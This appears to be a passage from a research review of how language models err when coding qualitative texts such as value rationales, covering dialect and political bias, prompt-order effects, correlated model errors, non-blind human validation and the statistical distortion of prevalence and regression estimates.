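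Model A gets the prevalence right because its misses and false alarms cancel out, but its errors could still be systematic. If religious participants wrote all 5 of the rationales it missed and secular participants wrote all 5 of those it wrongly flagged, the total would be correct but any comparison of the two groups would be wrong.

Random errors don't always cancel out. If 10 of 100 texts have a code and a model has a 5% chance of getting any text wrong, it would on average miss the code in 0.5 of those 10 texts and wrongly assign it to 4.5 of the other 90, for an estimated prevalence of 14% instead of 10%. So a model is likely to over-assign a rare code somewhat, even if it has the same chance of error on texts with and without the code.

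### Over-assignment and under-assignment

The PRISM model assigned codes more freely than the human coder did, but some other models err in the opposite direction. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) compared three small open models with human labels on tweets. Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3% of the rest. On hate speech, Mistral missed only 5% of the hateful tweets but wrongly flagged 60% of the others, and Qwen2.5 wrongly flagged 53%. Kotte suspects that the training that turns a model into an assistant influences these errors, but the three models differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

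Zephyr's errors on hate speech cancelled out. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the others, but its estimate that 43.0% of the tweets were hateful exactly matched the human labels.

Larger models with similar accuracy can also produce different prevalence estimates. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) used four models, each with five prompts, to code whether YouTube comments were rational. The three larger models, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3, matched the human codes on 84% or 85% of comments. But only four of the model and prompt combinations, all using Llama 3.3, gave a prevalence estimate that didn't differ significantly from the human one.

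Many of the errors were common to several models. All 20 combinations matched the human code on about 20% of the comments. If each had been 85% accurate and their errors had been independent, all 20 would have matched it on only about 4%. On the remaining comments, the models agreed with one another more than with people.

Whether a model seems to assign too many codes or too few can also depend on how researchers combine the human labels. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) counted a moral foundation as present in a tweet if at least one coder had marked it. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 68% of the tweets about loyalty and 65% of those about sanctity (called purity in Hoover and colleagues' data). A month later, *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) tested the same model on the same collection of tweets, but estimated each coder's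 reliability and inferred the most probable label. By that standard, the model missed only 20% of the loyalty tweets and 8% of the sanctity tweets.

Under the "any one coder" rule, a single careless label counts as a real instance, so a model that sensibly ignores it is scored as having missed one. The later paper therefore reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Across three datasets, it estimates that human coders missed 53% of the moral content and models missed 19%. Human coders had somewhat fewer false alarms, at 10% compared with 16% for models.

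An independent expert also reviewed posts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had, and agreed with the models in most cases. This is some evidence that human coders share a bias towards seeing too little moral content. However, Hoover and colleagues had told their coders to rely on explicit signals, while the models' prompt did not include this rule. Human coders may therefore have "missed" some of the moral content in the tweets because they were following instructions.

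### A preference for neutral codes

Models can also favour particular codes. In Kostina and colleagues' work, the models named security more often than the experts did. A preference for neutral codes would be especially damaging when coding value rationales, because it would hide opposition.

Kotte tested this with 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which had human labels marking them as opposed. Zephyr labelled 28% as opposed, and Mistral and Qwen2.5 each labelled 44% that way. All three shifted opposing tweets towards the no-stance label. Kotte tried adding language about safety and fairness to the prompt, describing the model as a labelling function, and letting it reason first. The best result was 54%, from Mistral with reasoning, and the safety language made Mistral worse.

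This evidence comes from small, older models and a single controversial subject, so the size of the error may differ for other models and subjects. But a team that codes direction as −1, 0 or 1 should check for it. A model that makes this error would code some rejections of human-like AI as mixed or unclear, and the remaining codes would make people seem less opposed than they are.

### Reading too literally and inferring too much

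*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) compares codes that people and a model wrote for remarks about robots. One participant worried about "sexism, racism, and ableism". The human coder wrote "Concern over ableism and other biases", while the model wrote "Concern about AI bias and discrimination". The paper faults the model for dropping ableism, which matters in research with vulnerable people. But the human coder was also selective, singling out ableism although the participant had listed it last of three.

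In other cases, the model coded a remark by one prominent word instead of its whole meaning. It also coded a comment about a participant's relationship with the robot as one about the robot's usefulness. A model that did this with value rationales would record wishes about how an AI treats people as wishes for a better tool.

*Beyond Human Judgment* gives an example of the opposite error, in which someone tells the owner of a stolen cat to call the police. No human coder saw any moral content, but Claude Sonnet 4 coded the comment for care, fairness and, because it appeals to the police, authority. Skorski and Landowska present this as moral content that people had missed. Care for the cat is a fair reading, but advising someone to report a theft is weak evidence that the writer values authority. A model that infers this freely might also code "it told me to see a doctor" for authority.

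Both kinds of error are more likely when the codebook doesn't specify how much to infer. *Qualitative coding schemes meet language models* (Fusaroli, 2026) describes a workshop where researchers used models to find moments in conversation when speakers repair a misunderstanding. Fusaroli recommends treating a model's literal reading as a test of the codebook, because disagreements can reveal an unwritten rule, a gap in the scheme or a case the text can't settle.

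*What is a protest anyway?* (2025) argues that if a definition is incomplete, a more accurate model will produce more consistent codes with the same bias. For example, if a codebook mistakenly leaves requests for sources out of "truthfulness", a better model will exclude them more reliably.

### Interviews with Rohingya refugees and their hosts

Errors are harder to notice when they depend on who is speaking. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) analyzes 2,407 interviews in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, in which Rohingya refugees and local residents described their hopes for their eldest child. The codebook separates concrete ambitions, such as becoming a doctor, from less tangible aspirations that concern values, such as living with dignity. Aspirations can be religious or secular. Other codes cover parents' ability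 to help, including their budget and their reliance on God.

Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews, one question and answer at a time. Ashwin and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 apply 19 of the codes. They prompted the models separately for each code and exchange, with a detailed definition and four worked examples that included the reasoning. They compared the models with their own method, iQual, which trains a small classifier for each code on the sociologists' coding. On interviews held back from training, the average F1 was 0.54 for iQual, 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.30 for both versions of Llama 2.

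All three language models over-assigned most codes, but they over-assigned some codes more than others. Secular aspirations appeared about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as often in GPT-3.5's, which would make these parents seem much more secular than the sociologists found them.

Ashwin and colleagues tested whether respondents' characteristics, including refugee status, age, sex, education, income, number of children and experience of trauma, predicted the coding errors. If the errors were random, these characteristics would not help to predict them. The characteristics predicted iQual's errors for 1 of the 19 codes, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% significance level, but they predicted the language models' errors for many codes.

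Some comparisons between groups changed direction as a result. In the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low educational ambitions significantly more often than hosts did. Hosts did so more often in GPT-3.5's codes, though the difference wasn't significant. GPT-3.5's codes also suggested that parents were more likely to have low educational ambitions if their eldest child was a boy, which the sociologists' codes did not support.

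Ashwin and colleagues liken these errors to preconceptions from the models' training data, which contains little about this population. Translation is another possible cause. The models were given machine translations into English. Interviews held in Rohingya had first been translated into Bengali, so the refugees' words probably went through one more translation than their hosts' did. A classifier trained on these interviews could learn to adjust for the effects of translation, but a general-purpose model was given only four examples.

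The comparison also favours iQual because it was trained on coding by the same team of sociologists whose codes served as the standard. If they misjudged refugees in some consistent way, iQual could reproduce the bias and still pass the test. This doesn't explain away the language models' errors, but iQual's result shows only a lack of bias relative to these coders.

The models are several generations old. The journal version, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), lists Llama 3 among its keywords and reaches the same conclusion, but it doesn't show how today's best models would do.

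### Names, dialects and languages

More recent models still respond to signs of a writer's identity. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, pairs of texts with the same content. One version was in Standard American English and the other in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. All 19 models were less likely to label the AAVE version professional in tone, by an average of 77 percentage points. The AAVE versions were also 15 points more likely to be labeled angry and 9 points more likely to be labeled toxic.

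The gap in professional tone is the largest, but the gap in anger matters more for coding values. "Professional" often refers to a conventional style of English, so human coders might show a similar gap. Ratings of anger should depend mainly on what someone says, which was the same in both versions. A model that rates text as angrier because it is in a dialect might code a request for respect as hostility.

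Törnberg's study has no human coders, so it can't show whether people would be fairer. Törnberg also created the AAVE versions by systematically applying features from a list, which may have made the dialect stronger than in everyday writing. Still, all the models erred in the same direction on tone and anger, so switching models would probably not solve the problem.

In a second experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in 211 short biographies. Most differences between names were a few percentage points. For instance, models were 6 points less likely to call someone self-disciplined if the name was typical of Black Americans. Hireability was an exception, as models favoured Black names by 3 points and Arab names by 8. Earlier studies of real employers found the opposite bias.

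Törnberg thinks that developers trained models to avoid this well-known form of discrimination and overcorrected. If so, the correction didn't extend to dialect, because the same models were 31 points less likely to call the writer of an AAVE text hireable. Value rationales rarely include the writer's name but always show how the person writes, so a check that only swaps names would miss the larger bias.

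Dialect bias also affects reward models, which score answers during alignment training with RLHF. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that these models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately, on average, for texts in African American Language than for texts in White Mainstream English.

Evidence on languages other than English is mixed. von der Heyde and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4 successfully labelled social media posts in other languages and another in which accuracy fell. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) found that a model prompted only in English gave total symptom scores that were too low by an average of 1.3 points for interviews in English, 4.8 in Spanish and 6.9 in Korean.

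The patients also came from different countries, so language may not be the only cause. But errors like these could make one population seem to care less about something than another. An international study of values, such as Anthropic's interviews in 70 languages, therefore needs human checks within individual languages as well as overall.

Not every comparison of groups finds a bias. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared how often a model disagreed with coders from different demographic groups in three datasets. None of the 21 tests showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. But the tests compared groups of coders, not groups of writers. A model could agree equally well with coders of every background and still misread texts by one group of writers, especially if the coders misread them too.

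### Political cues

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) used two versions each of ChatGPT and Llama 3 to repeat an experiment in which ten people had judged whether 200 Austrian policy statements were positive, negative or neutral about immigration. Each statement appeared with no party label or with the name of the Greens, the Social Democrats, the People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party.

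The labels affected people too, but less. The Green label made people 22 percentage points more likely to code a statement as positive, and it made the models 46 points more likely to do so in a comparable analysis. The models' figure falls to 14 points in an analysis that doesn't adjust for differences between statements. Only the Green and Freedom Party labels significantly affected people, whereas the labels of the two centrist parties also affected the models.

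Some use of the label is reasonable. A call for a "modern and objective immigration policy", which appears in one statement, probably means something different from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. But if the study is meant to measure the statements' content, the label adds an assumption about the speaker. Including a participant's politics or religion in the prompt would be the equivalent for value rationales. Teams should leave such details out unless the codebook requires them.

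This experiment shows that models associate parties with positions, not that they prefer the Greens. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in coding news articles. For election coverage, GPT and Llama models linked an article's sentiment to its perceived ideology, while human codes showed no significant link. GPT's codes no longer showed a significant link after it was fine-tuned on human labels. On the partisan topics where all the coders found a significant link, models and people agreed on its direction.

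Fine-tuning on human labels is a good remedy only if the human coders don't share a bias. Liu and Tian (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three trained people and five models code 2,560 messages from educators. For several codes, an expert who didn't know the source of the labels rejected the human consensus in favour of the models' reading. Training a model to match those coders would have made it worse on these codes.

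### Prompt wording and the order of codes

Rewording a prompt usually has a modest effect on capable models. In *What Makes a Good Response?*, Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate qualities such as specificity in 100 interview excerpts. Its average alpha with the median human rating was 0.74, and fell to 0.71 and 0.67 with two AI-generated rewordings of the prompts. Agreement among the human raters averaged about 0.70, so wording alone could move the model from just above that figure to just below it.

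Changing how a category is defined affects models' coding more than rewording the same definition. In Stolwijk and colleagues' study, models coded more comments as rational when given prompts based on another project's instructions. Rewording the original codebook had a much smaller effect than the choice of model.

The order and numbering of the codes can also change the result. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten recent models to sort 200 film reviews into five numbered categories from very negative to very positive. Reversing the numbers changed between 8.5% of the labels (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick). Reordering the worked examples changed between 10% and 33% of the labels, and moving the examples elsewhere in the prompt changed between 13.5% and 61.5%.

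Larger models weren't consistently more stable. Reversing the numbers changed 10.5% of labels for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 18% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but moving the examples changed 61.5% of Sonnet's labels and 22.5% of Haiku's. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. With sampling turned on, repeating an identical prompt changed up to 16% of labels, and for four of the ten models, reversing the numbers had no significant effect beyond this variation.

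Easier tasks show much smaller effects. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that rotating the list of options changed at most 2.4% of Gemma 4's labels on three tasks with three or five categories. The model was over 96% accurate on these tasks, so few labels were uncertain enough to change. Rotating a list is also a milder test than reversing what the numbers mean.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites earlier findings that models favour options near the top of a list and have more difficulty as the number of categories grows. Value codebooks are probably on the harder side, since they contain many overlapping codes. If a codebook listed "truthful" before "honest", a model that favoured earlier options would assign too many borderline texts to "truthful".

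Researchers can detect this by shuffling the codes and comparing the results. If they ask a separate yes-or-no question about each code, the model no longer has to choose between positions in a list, but Ashwin and colleagues' results show that this doesn't prevent over-assignment.

### Asking respondents to confirm their codes

The people who wrote the texts know what they meant, so asking them seems a natural way to catch errors. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, with an online survey of about 1,800 US adults in July 2024. A chatbot based on a model from the GPT-3 family coded open answers during the survey, using only the category names. It then asked a random third of respondents to confirm its codes. Three people later coded a sample of 100 answers to each question.

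| Question | Chatbot codes that respondents accepted | Chatbot codes that matched the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Most important national issue | 96% | 80% |
| View of the economy | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Respondents accepted nearly all of the chatbot's codes for the reasons behind their views of the economy, but the human coders agreed with only two-thirds. This gap is one of the largest, and these reasons are the closest to value rationales. Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence, the tendency of survey respondents to say yes.

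Respondents may have been right in some of these cases, because they knew things about their own views that the coders couldn't see. But that probably doesn't explain why fewer than 5% chose "None of the above" when the coders applied it to 10% to 40% of answers. It seems more likely that many accepted a category that didn't quite fit. Those who rejected the chatbot's code often chose a similar one, such as inflation instead of jobs, so the chatbot was seldom completely wrong.

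Asking respondents to confirm a model's codes would hide over-assignment, because they would approve many of the extra codes. A better design would let them choose from a list that includes "none of these" before they see the model's answer.

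## Does agreement with human coders show that the coding is right?

Agreement with human coders shows that a model's coding is reliable, in the sense that other coders reproduce it, but the coding may still be invalid because everyone can make the same mistake. If three people and a model all misread "let me decide" as a request for an autonomous AI, they would agree perfectly but record the opposite of what the writer wanted.

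Nakamura and colleagues make a good case for counting agreement as evidence of validity anyway. Like many measurement researchers, they hold that validity rests on many kinds of evidence that a measure means what it is taken to mean. Human coding has long been an accepted way to turn a researcher's concept into data. If a model's codes match people's about as closely as people's codes match one another's, and the model has difficulty with the same texts, it is probably using much of the same information. But a model that matches people will also match their shared mistakes, and the argument works only if the people coded without seeing the model's answers.

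A model can also agree with a human coder about as well as two people agree with each other and still fail on the clearest texts. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, used Llama 3.3 to code what happened to the disputed claim as one of four outcomes. The model's kappa with a human coder was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.54 between two people. Yet when both people chose the same outcome, the model chose it only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the study merged the outcomes into two, so the model could make the broad distinction but not the finer ones. The two people coded only 100 responses in common, so the exact figures are uncertain.

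### A blind test by an outside expert

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu and colleagues tested directly whether closer agreement with human coders means better coding. They used 2,560 messages from teachers on an AI platform for schools. The codebook had 72 codes, such as "grading" and "unit planning", and a message could receive any number of them. The three human coders trained together over three rounds and wrote the definitions that the models used. The five models were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-4o.

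By the usual standard, the models did badly. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.30 between a model and a person and 0.52 between two people. (The human figure comes from the 284 messages that several people coded, and the model figure from 2,210 messages, so the comparison is not exact.)

An expert with a doctorate in education and teaching experience then compared 855 pairs of code sets. Each pair showed two coders' codes for the same message, in random order and without names. The expert could prefer one set, call both adequate or call neither adequate. In 555 pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The expert preferred one set in 515 of these, choosing the person's 265 times (51.5%) and the model's 250 times. The 95% confidence interval for the human share runs from 47.0% to 55.9%, so people may have had a small advantage, but not a large one.

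Both results can be true because Jaccard similarity falls whenever two coders differ, regardless of which one is right. If the human coders all apply a code only when a teacher names the task, they will agree with one another and disagree with a model that also applies the code when the task is only implied. The expert's choices are evidence about which approach is better.

Liu and colleagues also looked at contested codes, which appear in only one of the two sets. They found four patterns:

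| Pattern | Example | Jaccard similarity | Expert preferred the set with the code: person applied it | Expert preferred the set with the code: model applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree with people, and the expert favours neither | Special education | 0.53, models and people | 64% | 64% |
| People agree with one another, but the expert prefers the models | English language arts skills | 0.48, between people | 30% | 61% |
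| Models disagree with people, and the expert prefers the models | Inquiry and deep questions | 0.15, models and people | 23% | 65% |
| Models disagree with people, and the expert prefers the people | Tiered scaffolding | Low, models and people | 86% | 27% |

The English language arts example is the most worrying for anyone who relies on agreement, because a similarity of 0.48 between people would normally count as evidence for their codes. The example of tiered scaffolding, which means adjusting support to students' different levels, is instead a reason for caution about the models. Teachers often only imply it, and the models applied the code where the expert thought it didn't belong. Many value codes also depend on inferring what people imply.

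Liu and colleagues conclude that the human coders sometimes shared an overly cautious reading. Their figures don't entirely fit this explanation. If people were only too cautious, the expert should usually have accepted the language arts code when a person did apply it, but the expert preferred the set without it in about 70% of those cases. Perhaps people also applied the code to the wrong messages. The expert may instead have been reacting to something else, since each choice was between whole sets, and a code in the winning set gets credit even if a different code determined the choice.

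The figures for single codes are also imprecise. Half of the codes had 18 or fewer contested pairs. If the expert sided with a code in 11 of 18 cases, or 61%, the true rate could be from about 36% to 83%. With more than 70 codes and so few cases for each, some codes would fit any given pattern by chance. The overall result is much more precise because it is based on 515 choices.

That overall result depends on which models took part. Against human coders, Claude Opus won 58.8% of its decisive comparisons, Gemini Flash 57.8%, GPT-5.5 49.1%, GPT-4o 39.8% and Claude Haiku 37.3%. Each figure comes from about 100 choices, and none differs reliably from 50% after correcting for testing five models. But the gap between Opus and Haiku is too large to attribute to chance. Liu and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind many preference models in RLHF. Its scores imply that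 Opus would beat the best human coder 52% of the time, effectively a tie, and GPT-4o 71% of the time.

Agreement with people was still useful for comparing the models. The three that did best with the expert had Jaccard similarities of 0.32 to 0.34 with human coders, while the two that did worst had 0.23 and 0.28. In this case, a team would have been right to use agreement to rule out weak models, but wrong to conclude that the remaining models coded worse than people.

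These results rest on one expert's judgement, so we can't tell how many of the choices another qualified person would have reversed. Hiding the source prevents favouritism towards people or models, but it doesn't remove other preferences. The three more successful models assigned between 1.64 and 2.10 codes per message on average, compared with 1.52 for people, while GPT-4o left 41% of messages uncoded. An expert who preferred sets with more codes would have produced part of this ranking. The better of two sets can also contain wrong codes.

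Liu and colleagues accept that a different expert might have sided with the human coders. Their study is therefore weak evidence that these coders were wrong, though it is good evidence that agreement with human coders and expert judgement can lead to different conclusions. Having several experts judge the same pairs would make the test much stronger.

### Agreement among models

A cheaper check is to have several models code the same texts. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, did this with statements that closely resemble value rationales about AI. Participants compared three AI advisors, which differed in whether their recommendations, their reasons or both matched the participant's values, and then explained their preference in writing. Claude Opus 5.5 built a codebook of 14 codes from 95 of these explanations. Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5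 applied it independently, and a code counted if at least two models assigned it.

The three language models that coded the explanations in Park and colleagues' study had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.96 overall and at least 0.93 for every code except "general quality", which had 0.67. People coding values usually reach about 0.5. But the study reports no human coding of the same explanations, so the high kappa shows only that similar models would produce nearly the same counts. The three models also weren't very independent, since one had written the codebook and two came from the same company.

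Suppose a participant called an advisor "fair" and meant that it hadn't judged them. All three models might assign the code "balanced / fair", which the codebook defines as considering several sides. Kappa for that code was 1.00, and it would be just as high if the models had all made this mistake. The risk to the paper is small because its main findings come from participants' choices of advisor, but the risk would be much larger in a study whose findings were the codes themselves.

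Models often make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so a team that picks the best models available may get judgments that are less independent than it expects.

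A majority vote among models helps less when they make the same mistakes. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Researchers can detect shared errors on a legal test by looking up the answers, but in value coding they usually can't tell a shared misreading from a correct reading.

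Agreement among models still helps predict whether people will assign a code. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people assigned 12% of the codes that only one of the five models assigned, and 63% of those that all five assigned. But people also assigned codes that no model did. These made up 32% of people's codes, and a vote among the models could not have recovered them.

Discussion between models may not solve this problem. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had two AI coders separately code texts from education, law, sociology and medicine, then debate the cases where they differed. Accuracy was higher when the debates were intense and ended without agreement. This is only an association, but it suggests that researchers shouldn't take an easy consensus as a sign of correct coding.

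Consistency within a single model is even weaker evidence that the coding is right. When Liu and colleagues ran four of their models again, kappa between the two runs ranged from 0.87 to 0.995. The four included at least one of the two models that the expert rated lowest, GPT-4o and Haiku. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, warns that models are often more consistent than human raters but may reproduce systematic biases.

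### Human coders who have seen the model's labels

Human checks are much less useful if the people see the model's answers first. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 mini to code Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. The codes covered 21 values, such as affordability and meaningful human control, and whether the user felt the agent had supported each value. To check the coding, six people in three pairs reviewed 400 posts. They made their decisions separately, but they could see the model's labels as they did so.

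Kappa between the people ranged from 0.80 to 0.98 across the different kinds of code, and the model's accuracy ranged from 90% to 99%. Clear definitions may explain some of this unusually high agreement, but Ma and colleagues say that the check was not blind. Two people who both lean towards the model's suggestion will also agree with each other, so the procedure can raise the human benchmark along with the model's score. They also report macro-F1, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. It ranged from 0.60 to 0.92, so the model did poorly on some categories even under these favourable conditions.

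Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) show how strong the effect can be in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They recruited 410 crowd workers to code excerpts from community conversations. In the main part of the experiment, five people coded each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccination in New York. Some worked unaided, while others saw codes suggested by GPT-4.

| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
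|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's codes that at least three of five people assigned | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's codes that all five people assigned | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the human majority | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts coded "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

Only the human codes differ between the two columns, and this made GPT-4 look far more accurate. It also changed the findings, as basing decisions on data went from the rarest personal motive for vaccination to one of the more common ones.

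Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the effect, since people who saw suggestions failed simple comprehension checks about as often as people who didn't. Some of the change may have been an improvement, because a suggestion can remind a coder of a code they had overlooked. The experiment has no independent standard for separating useful reminders from undue influence. Either way, codes chosen with a model's suggestions are not a fair test of that model.

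Specialists may be harder to influence than crowd workers. In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), trained researchers removed a model's codes when these lost the speaker's meaning. One rejected the category "Professional (dis)engagement" because the speaker was still committed to their work. But researchers can report only the suggestions they noticed and rejected. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), analysts at first questioned a model's overly general labels. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the analysts' lists of topics still differed depending on whether they had seen the model's list.

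A blind check takes little extra work. For *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a review of software engineering research, two people coded 100 papers without seeing the model's labels or each other's. On the 88 papers with complete labels, their kappa with each other for the problem each paper addressed was 0.62, and the model's kappa with them ranged from 0.64 to 0.80. These figures are less impressive than those in the OpenClaw study but easier to trust. The PRISM study falls between the two in trustworthiness because one of its two human coders had seen the model's results.

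### Asking the person who wrote the rationale

The writer of a rationale knows what they meant, which neither a coder nor an outside expert can know for certain. Writers can therefore help check a model's interpretation, as participants did in *AI and My Values*. In that study, 20 people chatted with a chatbot for about a month. A model then used the conversations to predict each person's answers to a Schwartz values questionnaire, and participants reviewed its answers and reasons in an interview.

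Participants caught errors that an outside coder could easily have missed. One had described themselves as embarrassed to exist, and the model gave the highest possible rating to the importance of never being shamed by others. The participant chose a middling rating and said they didn't really care what other people thought. The model also inferred that wealth was unimportant to someone partly because they had mentioned a cheap but good kebab.

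The participants' questionnaire answers weren't a perfect standard either. Most participants preferred the chart of their own answers to the model's chart, but some who chose the model's said they had misread questions or tended to pick answers in the middle. Participants may also have recognised their own answers in the charts, which would have made them more likely to prefer the questionnaire chart.

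A persuasive explanation from the model can change a participant's answer. One participant had given 5 out of 6 to the importance of living in a secure and stable country. The model gave 2 because the subject had never come up in their chats. After reading its explanation, the participant agreed, saying they just didn't think about it. They may have realised that their original answer was wishful, or a fluent argument may have persuaded them to disown a value they really held. The paper recognises this problem and treats participants' judgements as evidence of perceived alignment only.

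A moderately positive rating from a participant is very weak evidence that a model has understood them. In another part of the study, models answered questions in the participants' place, and participants rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer sounded like them, without knowing how the researchers had produced it. Answers based on their chats averaged between 4.8 and 5.0, depending on the type of question. Answers based on opposite values averaged between 2.3 and 3.1, so people didn't accept everything. But answers based on random values still averaged between 3.4 and 3.7, around the middle of the scale.

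In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman involved people earlier, while GPT-4 was still identifying their values. GPT-4 interviewed Americans about how a chatbot should answer contentious questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asked about past choices and what they had paid attention to when making them. It then removed anything that was only a means to an end and wrote the rest as a "values card", with a title, a summary and a list of things to pay attention to. "Honesty" could become a card about matching claims to the evidence or one about speaking from the heart. A card is more specific than a code, so a person can more easily recognise a mistake in it.

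In the study, 97% of participants arrived at a values card, including some who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". This completion rate doesn't establish that the cards were accurate. Klingefjord and colleagues see moving beyond divisive slogans as an advantage because the resulting values are more personal and easier for others to relate to. But if someone's main conviction is that abortion is wrong, a card about supporting people in distress might leave out what they most wanted to say. The interview could have uncovered a deeper value or steered them towards a more agreeable one, and they might endorse the card either way.

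Researchers could make such checks more demanding by showing writers several possible readings of their rationale, including one written for someone else's rationale, before giving any explanation. They could also ask again a few weeks later without showing the earlier answer. Even then, writers can confirm only what they meant. Someone who wrote "this answer was fairer" can say whether they meant equal space for both sides, but a person who knows the codebook still has to decide which code fits that meaning.

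## How do coding errors change a study's conclusions, and can they be corrected?

Studies of values usually report totals and comparisons, such as the share of people who ask for truthfulness or the difference between religious and secular participants. Coding errors can distort both. If people also code a random sample of the texts, researchers can estimate how much the errors changed a result and correct it.

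### Prevalence, group differences and regressions

The prevalence a model reports depends on the true prevalence p, the share of texts with the code that the model finds, and the share of other texts that it wrongly flags:

reported prevalence = share found × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)

Suppose a model finds 80% of the rationales in which participants ask for respect and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If 20% of younger participants and 40% of older ones ask for respect, the model's labels give 24% and 38%. The real difference of 20 percentage points shrinks to 14. When the error rates are the same in both groups, a difference always shrinks in this way, here to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 of its true size.

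Coding errors can create a false difference between groups when the error rates vary between them. Suppose that 20% of both religious and secular participants ask for respect, and the model detects 80% of these requests in each group, but its false-alarm rate is 20% for religious participants and 10% for secular ones. It would then code 32% of religious participants and 24% of secular ones as asking for respect. With 5,000 texts per group, this false difference of 8 points would be highly statistically significant, and coding more texts would make it look more certain.

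Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found an error of this kind in 1.25 million news comments. Toxicity fell slightly deeper in a reply thread when crowd workers labeled the comments, by 0.12 percentage points per level, but rose by 0.93 points per level when Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled them. Haiku tended to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. It flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without "you" or its variants, and 51% of those with at least four uses of these words. Deeper replies address other people more often, so Haiku flagged more of them.

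Yue and Vance prove that even if a model's labels agree with the human labels at a kappa of 0.9, the trend calculated from the model's labels could be anywhere from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level in the same data.

A regression estimates how a code depends on several characteristics at once, and coding errors distort its estimates in similar ways. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug raised the log-odds of a side effect by 1.0. Three simulated coders then labeled the records.

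| Simulated coder | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true effect 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more side effects in patients who took the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more side effects in the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate coder distorted the effect least, because its errors had nothing to do with who took the drug.

Yang and Wang also reanalysed two published studies with eight models. In a trial of a literacy programme, human scores of pupils' essays gave an effect of 0.44, and the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the effect closest to 0.44. The other study had found that Russian state television was more likely to mention the country's officials in good economic news than in bad. Two of the eight models reversed this finding. The human result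 isn't certain either, because crowd workers had coded the original news reports. A researcher who used only one model would not have seen that the models disagreed.

*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reviewed communication studies that used automated coding and found that researchers largely ignored the bias from coding errors.

### How often the conclusions are wrong

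Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of these effects in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They had 18 models code texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies, using at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour manifestos.

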